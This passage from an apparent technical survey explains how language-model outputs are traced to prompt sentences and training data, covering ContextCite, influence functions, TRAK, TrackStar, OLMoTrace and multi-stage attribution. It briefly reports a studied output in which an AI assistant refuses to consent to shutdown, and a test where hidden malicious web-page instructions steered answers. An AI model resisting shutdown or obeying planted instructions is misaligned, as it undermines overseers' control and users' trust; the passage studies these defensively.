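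3. For each shortened prompt, compute the probability p that the model gives to the original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Convert each probability to log(p/(1 − p)), here called the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. Fit the linear model below, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing.
6. Use the weights w₁, w₂, … as the attribution scores.

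predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

For a small invented example, suppose a user asks when Ana Ruiz's clinic opened, and the model answers "1994". The prompt contains three sentences:

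- A: Ana Ruiz founded the Harbour Clinic.
- B: The Harbour Clinic opened in 1994.
- C: The clinic has a garden.

With three sentences there are only eight possible prompts, so we can test them all.

| Sentences present | Probability of "1994" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None, or C | 1.8% | −4 |
| A, or A and C | 4.7% | −3 |
| B, or B and C | 73% | 1 |
| A and B, or all three | 88% | 2 |

Adding B raises the log-odds by 5, adding A raises them by 1, and adding C changes nothing. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The penalty that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used would shrink A's weight to 0.96 and B's to 4.96, and leave C's at 0. It would also set C's weight to 0 if adding C raised the log-odds by 0.03.

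These scores can reveal problems that a support check would miss. If the model misreads a sentence, its claim may have no support in any passage, but the misread sentence should still get a high score. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page should also get a high score if it influenced the response. In tests with such instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

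A low score is harder to interpret. A sentence can support a statement and still score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training. The method can also miss indirect use. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model may have derived the age from the birth year in the answer. That year stays in place when ContextCite removes the birth year from the prompt.

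### Cost, faster methods and rivals

With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. Removing one sentence at a time, known as leave-one-out, would take about 166 runs for an average article in TyDi QA, one of the test sets. The number of runs ContextCite needs grows mainly with the number of sentences that affect the answer, and only slowly with the length of the prompt. ContextCite also requires the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't get.

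Using attention weights takes much less compute because the model calculates them anyway. Averaging them over all heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for another small model, Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which instead learns how much to rely on each head by comparing attention weights with the effects of removing text from training examples. Once trained, AT2 can attribute new answers to their sources without removing any text. It is about as reliable as methods that remove text for every answer, and several times more efficient.

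Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with three other methods: AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out with less computation; TracLLM, which searches long prompts for influential passages; and TokenShapley, which scores single tokens. ContextCite was best at predicting how randomly removing parts of the context changes the probability of an answer, the task its weights are fitted to. TracLLM was usually best at finding the passages that determined whether the model answered correctly.

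Trinh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the material behind half of the passages and scored the same passages again. The two rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. They consider this a fault, because the passages support the answer as well as they did before. But if the scores are meant to measure how much a passage caused the answer, some change is reasonable, because a model that has learned a fact relies less on the passage. A passage with a low score may therefore still be useful to a user who wants evidence for a claim.

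### When the prompt repeats a fact

Removal also gives misleading scores when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose sentence C in the example now reads "The Harbour Clinic has treated patients since its opening in 1994", so that either B or C is enough for the answer. With all three sentences, the probability of "1994" is 88%. Removing only B or only C leaves it at 88%, but removing both lowers it to 4.7%. Leave-one-out therefore gives B and C scores of zero, although both contain the date.

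ContextCite does better because some of its random subsets lack both sentences. Fitted to all eight prompts without a penalty, it gives B and C a weight of 2.5 each, half of what B had before. But its linear model then predicts that removing B alone would lower the probability from 96% to 68%, when in fact nothing would change. The weights also shrink quickly as copies accumulate. If m sentences give the date, each gets a weight of:

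w = 5/2^(m − 1)

With five such sentences, each has a weight of about 0.3, less than sentence A's weight of 1, even though A doesn't contain the date. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest setting aside a few of the shortened prompts to check how well the linear model predicts them before trusting the scores.

Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents with text and images, in which the same fact may appear on several pages. For half of the questions whose answer also appeared on another page, the top five search results included both the page marked as the source and a page that repeated the answer. In such cases, hiding the marked passage may not change the model's answer, and a benchmark could wrongly score the model as not having used the document.

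*Jevidence* (2026) trains a model to predict leave-one-out scores. On 3,279 questions, its predictions agreed with human-marked evidence better than the scores it was trained on. It still found the evidence when there were several copies, and when the model under test did not rely on the prompt to answer correctly. This makes it useful for showing readers where to look, although when the model under test did not rely on the prompt, the text it identifies supports the answer but did not cause it.

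A more direct remedy is to simultaneously remove all the sentences that state the same fact. In the example, this would show that the date in the prompt mattered, though not which sentence supplied it. A system that shows only one link still has to choose which document to cite. Either document would be a correct citation, so *CITECHOICE* (2026) treats this choice as allocating credit and studies how presenting the documents differently affects which one gets it.

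## Tracing an output to the training data

Contributive attribution is harder for training data than for a prompt, because measuring the effect of removing a training document requires retraining the model. Researchers therefore estimate that effect, or search the training data for text that resembles the output. The two approaches often find different documents.

### The question and the cost of answering it

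The exact question is how an output would change if the model had been trained without one example but otherwise in the same way. Researchers usually measure this change using the output's loss, which falls as the output's probability rises. If the loss would be higher without the example, the example made the output more likely.

Testing by experiment whether a training example affected an output requires retraining the model without that example, so each example needs its own training run. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million passages. Testing every passage this way would have taken at least 365 million runs, and even one is expensive. Training is also partly random, so each comparison would need several runs to separate the effect of removing the passage from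 noise.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique from statistics to estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. They calculated how the trained weights would shift if the example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolated to full deletion.

The calculation needs a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient of a loss contains a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes the curvature of the loss. Where the curvature is high, one example moves the lowest point of the loss only a little.

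Let θ stand for the weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples.

1. Training ends at the weights θ̂ that minimize R, so the gradient of R is zero there.
2. Suppose z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The new minimum is a small step Δ away from θ̂, and the gradient of the new sum is zero there.
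3. Close to θ̂, the gradient of R is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R. The extra term adds about ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the step gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
6. Multiplying this step by the gradient of the loss on the answer gives the effect on the answer:

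change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(answer) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Every term comes from the existing model. A positive result means z made the answer more likely, and a negative result means z made it less likely.

### The mean of 1, 2 and 9

The approximation can be far off, as a model with a single parameter θ shows. Fitting θ to the numbers 1, 2 and 9 by minimizing the average of ½(z − θ)² gives their mean, 4. At θ = 4, the gradient for z = 9 is −5 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting 9 will change θ by (1/3) × (−5), or about −1.67. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5.

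The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature that 9 contributed, which disappears along with it. For a mean of n numbers, the two results are:

estimated change = −(z − mean)/n

true change = −(z − mean)/(n − 1)

With three numbers the estimate is a third too small, but with 1,000 it is only 0.1% too small. The method therefore suits large training sets, as long as researchers delete one example at a time.

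The effect of deleting a group is harder to estimate. Deleting both 2 and 9 leaves only 1 and lowers the mean by 3, but adding the two separate estimates (+0.67 and −1.67) predicts a fall of 1. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out this weakness and add a correction that improves the estimates for linear models. Group estimates matter for language models because many pages can state the same fact, as with the diameter of the moon, and it is then useful to know what would happen if all of them were removed.

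Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not fully converged, the correlation was still 0.86.

### Why large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, and neither is true for a large language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the gradient in step 1 is not zero.

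Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified formula, which replaces H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. It approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit z a little better or worse, with a penalty for any large change in its weights or its other outputs. This is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the same as training from the start without z. An example that mattered early in training, by helping the network form some general ability, could get a low score.

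Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame fine-tuning that may not have converged and errors in approximating the Hessian. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in the model's behavior.

### Scaling to billions of weights

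Model size is a separate problem, because a model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with more than 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers also need the gradient for every training example they want to score.

Grosse and colleagues approximated the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This method, called EK-FAC, was about as accurate as the standard one and much faster. They also processed dozens of questions together so that they had to compute each training gradient only once. These two steps let them apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. However, they covered only the feed-forward sublayers and searched only part of the training data, usually at least 10 million sequences.

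Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shortened the gradients instead. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes the method, TRAK multiplies each gradient g by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ. Apart from a factor that depends on how well the model already fits the training example, the score is:

score = φ(answer) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)

Φ is the table of shortened training gradients, and ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. Random shortening roughly preserves how well two vectors line up, but only if enough numbers remain. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that with too few numbers, TRAK may fail to distinguish influential examples from unrelated ones.

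Chang and colleagues found that TRAK performed poorly in a large search. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.401 at picking out the sentences that stated a fact from about 300 candidates, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates. Their own method, TrackStar, reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales every gradient to the same length, because long and irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest. It then gives less weight to whatever all questions of one type have in common, such as their template. Storing the gradients for all 365 million passages took 87 terabytes, but the researchers could then search the whole corpus for any new question.

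### What influential text looks like

Grosse and colleagues found that outputs were influenced by many training sequences. They measured a sequence's influence as the change in the logarithm of an output's probability when one more copy of the sequence is added to the training data. Values above 0.1, which make the output at least about 11% more likely, were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for the eight outputs they plotted. Influence was still uneven, and in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

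The kind of text in the top sequences also changed with model size. In one output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The 810-million-parameter model's top sequences shared short phrases with this output, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise about bishops or Israeli politics. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

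A training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models recall facts less well when a question reverses the usual direction.

These results concern four pre-trained models, all smaller than the assistant that wrote many of the outputs. They suggest how a response became possible, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another.

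### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Chang and colleagues tested whether the most influential passages are the ones that state the fact in the answer. Using 5,415 facts, they compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model being studied. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares texts by meaning, using vectors from a separate model.

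To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over each method's top ten passages. The mean reciprocal rank in the table is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first passage that states the fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
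|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Plain word search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the answer.

The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar chooses passages whose gradients line up with the answer's, and a training step on such a passage should make the answer more likely. But Park and colleagues had found the same pattern by deleting text and retraining. They fine-tuned a small language model on short texts, chose 50 questions it had learned to answer, and removed different sets of texts before fine-tuning it again. Accuracy fell by 12% when they removed the texts that state the facts, by 10% when they removed BM25's choices, and by 34% when they removed TRAK's.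 Yet TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding texts that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.77.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from different texts. For example, it could infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text stating that the pyramid is in Giza and another stating that Giza is in Egypt. The model may also learn from the form of sentences, for example by answering that a person from Korea is Korean after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Labelling errors in the test may also have contributed.

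TrackStar's top passages support these explanations. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The passage doesn't state the answer, but it could teach a model to associate the name with Ethiopia. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about video games for the question of which city Cadillac began in.

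Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as model size and the amount of training text increased. The gap may therefore be narrower in today's much larger models. It had not closed in the largest model they tested, where even sentences known to state a fact affected the answer less than the passages TrackStar selected did.

### Matching word sequences with OLMoTrace

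If the aim is to show users related training text quickly, exact matching is much cheaper. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It compares a response with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in these steps:

1. Find every word sequence in the response that appears exactly in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence.
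2. Keep the sequences least likely to occur by chance. To rank them, multiply together how common each token is in the training data, so that long sequences with rare words come first. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each sequence.
4. Merge overlapping sequences, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the whole conversation.

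The first step is fast because the software prepares an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The software can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The longest match for a piece of the response is always next to the place where that piece would belong in the list, so each starting point needs only one lookup. Tracing a typical response of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

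A user who sees the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open a matching page and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence or citations for it. The model might have produced the same words without that page, since it could have learned them from hundreds of others or put them together from common phrases. If the model learned the fact from a document that worded it differently, that document would not appear among the matches. A match also doesn't show that a claim is true, since the page may quote the claim in order to deny it.

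Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the OLMoTrace method on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace worked well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many programs share.

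### Invented articles with known sources

It is rarely known which documents in real training data a model's claim came from. In *DataDignity* (May 2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier created a test case where the source is known. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then continued pre-training nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on those articles. Since the facts were invented, a model that answered a question about them correctly had almost certainly learned the answer from the articles or rewritten versions of them.

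Attribution methods had to rank the articles by how well they supported each answer. To make this harder, the researchers wrote "anti-documents", which closely resemble an article but leave out or alter the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised some of the questions. Their own method is a small network trained to score an answer high when it is paired with its source and low when it is paired with an anti-document or another wrong text. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

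The table gives the share of answers for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. For the middle column, the researchers picked the best of eleven search methods separately for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best existing search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
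| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The gain is probably real, but its size depends on which methods the ranker is compared with. The eleven methods did not include BM25, which did so well in the earlier studies. The only one based on shared words compared a short answer with a whole article, and it found almost nothing for the two largest models. The ranker also needs training examples with known sources, which developers usually don't have for web text. It searched thousands of documents rather than billions.

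The test measures support more directly than cause, and Li and colleagues describe a high rank only as evidence of support. The models apparently trained on the anti-documents too, so an altered fact in one of them could have caused a wrong answer, but the test never counts an anti-document as a source.

### Reversing the question

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ask how training on the output would affect the model's loss on each training example. The influence formula gives some reason to expect results similar to those from asking how training on each example affects the loss on the output, because swapping the example and the output leaves the product of their gradients and H⁻¹ unchanged.

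One method, published in June 2026, makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the output being traced more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures the loss on every training example under both copies and ranks the examples with the largest difference highest. This avoids computing a gradient for each training example.

The researchers trained two small models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. They tested each method's top ten examples by training the model on them for one step. The table gives the average change in the output's probability, in either direction, as a percentage of its original value.

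| Examples chosen by | Wikipedia model | Gutenberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Bidirectional method | 77.7% | 355.1% |

TrackStar clearly beat BM25 in its creators' tests, but it did no better than chance on Wikipedia when Berdoz and colleagues tested it. They left out its adjustment for the type of question, used much smaller models, and counted falls in probability as well as rises. Because results depend so much on the set-up, it is hard to name a best method overall.

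For four outputs, they also retrained the Gutenberg model without each method's top examples. Removing the bidirectional method's choices, at most 0.6% of the training data, raised the loss on those outputs the most. This is stronger evidence than the one-step test, but it comes from only four outputs. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every new output requires two passes over the whole training set. The Wikipedia training set had 230 million tokens, and OLMo's is about 20,000 times as large.

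### Checking a method without the right answer

The checks that researchers use in place of full retraining measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Check | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked examples and retrain | Whether the output depended on them as a group | Affordable only for small models or fine-tuning |
| Retrain on many random subsets | Whether the scores predict the effect of changing the data | Takes 100–500 training runs |
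| Train one more step on the top-ranked examples | Whether they can still move the finished model | Tests adding text late, not leaving it out |
| Compare with an adjusted copy of the finished model | Whether the calculation is accurate | Not whether it answers the original question |
| Look for passages that state the fact | Whether the source supports the claim | Ignores cause |
| Plant invented facts | Whether the method finds a known source | Small, artificial collections |

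Park and colleagues introduced the second check, the linear datamodeling score. For each subset of the training data, they add up the examples' attribution scores to predict the output of a model trained on that subset, then measure how well the predictions rank the actual outputs. Fitting a linear model directly to such training runs gives the most accurate attribution scores, but it can take tens of thousands of runs. ContextCite takes the same approach with sentences in a prompt.

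Another option is to check whether different methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal vectors, separate text models and shared words mostly produced different rankings, though agreement varied by task. Even methods of the same kind agreed only moderately. Agreement wouldn't prove that a ranking is right, but this much disagreement means that a list of "the most influential documents" depends heavily on the method used to compile it.

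In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argued in November that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pre-training data. Developers would use it to identify a property that makes text useful or harmful, turn that property into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on a new corpus. The rule would have to beat simpler filters at the same total cost, including the cost of the attribution. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position is wrong if such rules fail this test.

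They also stress that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are separate experiments, so an estimate for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. They cite researchers who used influence scores to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores contained useful information, but whole documents were the wrong unit. When the researchers instead scored short runs of tokens and penalized the model for learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

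This is a good standard for developers because it replaces an unobservable truth with a measurable result. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know where one claim came from, because a rule could improve the next model without identifying the source of anything the current one has written.

### False claims that no document contains

A false claim may repeat an error in the training data, such as a myth on a web page, but Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can produce errors even when its training data has none. When a claim has no source, text matching may find nothing or only fragments. Influence methods always produce a ranking, so they list "top" documents for an invented birthday just as they do for a real one. TrackStar's scores make this worse because they measure how closely two gradients align, not how much a document affects the answer.

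Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". For the rest, the passages mostly matched only part of the claim, which suggests the model had guessed from partial information. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of a work called *Présent*, one of the top passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was "only available in English".

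The share of wrong answers with a source somewhere in the training data is probably higher than 28.5%, because TrackStar found a passage stating the fact for only about half of the true facts, whereas BM25 found one for 84.5%. The classifier that judged the passages also made mistakes, accepting some that didn't state the fact and rejecting some that did.

When an output has no source in the training data, the cause is probably a pattern spread across many documents. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a framework that traces hallucinations to word associations strong enough to outweigh the correct ones. Deleting any single document would barely weaken such an association.

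One of the models that Berdoz and colleagues trained gave the height of Mount Everest as 8,948 metres, about 100 metres too high. A developer could start by searching the training data for "8,948". If a page contains that number next to Everest's name, correcting the page might help, though the model could have made the same mistake without it. If no page does, an influence method might list articles about other Himalayan peaks. These articles would help explain why the model produced a plausible height, but deleting them would remove true information, and the model would probably still guess the height.

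## Telling prompt, fine-tuning and pre-training sources apart

A claim in a model's answer can appear in the prompt, the fine-tuning data and the pre-training text at once. Researchers have a test for each source, but each test works well only when the claim is missing from the other two. When all three contain the claim, each test may show no effect from the source it checks.

### One claim, three tests

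In an invented example, a hospital's chatbot answers that the Harbour Clinic opened in 1994. The date appears in a leaflet that the software placed in the prompt, in questions and answers that the hospital used to fine-tune the model, and on several web pages in the pre-training data.

The prompt is the easiest to test. The hospital deletes the date from the leaflet and asks again, which takes one more run.

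To test whether fine-tuning affected the answer, the hospital can ask the pre-trained version of the model the same question, without the leaflet. If that version gives another date, fine-tuning probably accounts for the difference. But fine-tuning also taught the model to answer questions, so the pre-trained version needs a few sample questions and answers in its prompt to make the comparison fair. A stricter test is to repeat the fine-tuning without the clinic's examples.

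Other methods compare the two versions more broadly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent examines the model before and after fine-tuning and infers what the fine-tuning was for. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour changed. Either method might reveal that the hospital had trained the model on its own services, but not that one example supplied the date.

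Researchers can search the pre-training text for the date, as OLMoTrace does, or estimate the pages' effect with influence functions. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of such estimates that took 2,550 training runs to cover 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 short sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models each leaving out a different one of the 50 examples.

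### When each source seems to have no effect

Suppose that the leaflet, the fine-tuning examples or the web pages would each be enough for the model to answer "1994".

| Removed | Still available | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 1994 |
| Leaflet | Fine-tuning examples, web pages | 1994 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Leaflet, web pages | 1994 |
| Web pages | Leaflet, fine-tuning examples | 1994 |
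| Any two | One | 1994 |
| All three | None | No correct answer, except by luck |

A test that removes one source at a time scores all three at zero, although the model needed at least one of them. Filling in the whole table would take two pre-training runs, with and without the web pages, each followed by two versions of the fine-tuning. Developers are unlikely to do that for a large model to trace one date.

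Even the whole table does not settle how to divide the credit among the sources. One method, the Shapley value, averages a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. Here each source would get a third, because whichever is added first supplies the answer and the others add nothing. This division is fair, but it does not describe what happened when the chatbot answered.

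The hospital could also change the leaflet's date to 1997 and see whether the answer changes. But this would introduce a conflict that the original prompt didn't contain. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that such conflicts mix up where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a disagreement.

They instead trained probes on examples with only one available source. If a model could recall a name without help, they removed the name from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to use its weights. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to use the passage. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes separated the two cases with an F1 score of about 0.95–0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that read only the passages reached about 0.65–0.67, so the passages' wording explains part of the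 result but not most of it. Because every training example had only one source, it is unclear what the probe's output means when both sources are available.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) studies documents that are in the prompt and were probably also in the pre-training data. Its method had an AUROC of 0.84–0.97 on a set of books but 0.48–0.55, about chance, on another dataset.

### Many copies within one stage

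The same problem arises when a single stage contains many copies of a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They varied N, the number of documents that teach each fact, and measured what share of those documents appeared in an attribution method's top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Plain word search still worked well because each function had a unique name.

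Part of the cause is the loss that these methods use. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

If the model already gives the token "1994" a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − p shrinks its gradient to a hundredth. The token that states a fact therefore gives a weaker signal when the model has learned the fact well. Yu and colleagues instead used the gradient on the right and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This makes it easier to find all 50 documents, but the model would still have learned the fact if any one of them had been missing.

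Some benchmarks may understate how hard it is to tell sources apart, because they leave out questions whose answer appears in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* examined a method of building test questions that hides each part of a page in turn and discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared only once on the page, but only 11 of the 30 whose answer appeared more than once.

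### Why scores change between training stages

The influence formula assumes that the weights minimize a loss that includes the training example. This assumption fails for a pre-training page after fine-tuning, which minimizes a different loss on different data. The page affects the final model only through the weights that fine-tuning started from. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) therefore describes the original formula as unsuitable for measuring the influence of pre-training data on a fine-tuned model, and proposes one that covers several stages.

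A score can even change sign, as it does in the model with one parameter θ. Pre-training on 1, 2 and 9 sets θ to their mean, 4, and leaving out the 9 sets it to 1.5. Suppose that fine-tuning then moves θ halfway to 10, and that the right output is 6, with a loss of ½(6 − θ)².

| | θ with the 9 | θ without it | Loss with the 9 | Loss without it | Effect of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.1 | Helps |
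| After fine-tuning | 7 | 5.75 | 0.5 | 0.03 | Harms |

The pre-training data is the same in both rows. Fine-tuning pushed θ past the right output, so the example that had brought θ closer now takes it too far.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that influence also changes during a single training run. It can flip sign or peak sharply when the model moves from one phase of learning to the next. They showed this in a toy model and then in language models.

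Reinforcement learning makes sources even harder to tell apart because the model trains on its own answers. If a rewarded answer contains the clinic's date, training on it makes the model more likely to give that date, even though the date originally came from another source.

It is less clear how unstable the scores are in practice. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, state that attribution signals become unstable when data and objectives shift between stages. They cite the 2024 study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, but that study attributed its poor results to other causes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), however, used GPT-2 to score fine-tuning examples, both before and after the model was fine-tuned. Training data selected with either set of scores was about equally useful. That test kept the top 60% of examples, which requires only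 a rough ranking, and the objective was the same throughout. Scores may therefore carry over well enough for choosing data but still be a poor guide to the source of a single claim.

With open training data, researchers can trace a statement directly through the stages of training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) did this for statements that models make about themselves. It counted the relevant phrases in two pre-training corpora and two collections of later training data, then tracked them through 66 pre-training checkpoints and three later stages. When the fine-tuned models were given the task without the usual chat formatting, most of the trained self-description disappeared. Researchers comparing models before and after fine-tuning therefore have to keep the format the same, or they will mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of training.

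### What fine-tuning adds

Some experiments suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it has already stored. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued the pre-training of a small model on documents about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. The model correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the other half. Those facts were not in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning must have helped the model produce facts it had learned earlier. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly during fine-tuning, which also supports this view.

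But fine-tuning can also add facts. Mo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions about fictitious authors, among other data. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new questions about those authors rose from 6.9% to 73.4%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 8.1% to 55.0%. Because the authors are fictitious, earlier knowledge of them can't explain the gains. Yu and colleagues' invented functions are another example.

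The data probably accounts for most of the difference. General instructions contain few new facts and mostly change how a model responds, while repeated training on particular facts adds them to the model. Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning may not show where a single claim came from, because models often can't recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. If the pre-trained model fails on the clinic question and the fine-tuned one succeeds, fine-tuning may have added the date or only made it easier to recall.

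### Training a model to name its sources

Developers could avoid some of this work by labelling the data before training. Khalifa and colleagues gave each document an identifier and trained the model to output it with the answer. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on real text, using document titles as the identifiers. DebugLM, a system Mo and colleagues presented in March 2026, labels whole datasets.

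| | Khalifa and colleagues | Huang, Chen and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | TinyLlama 1.1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B |
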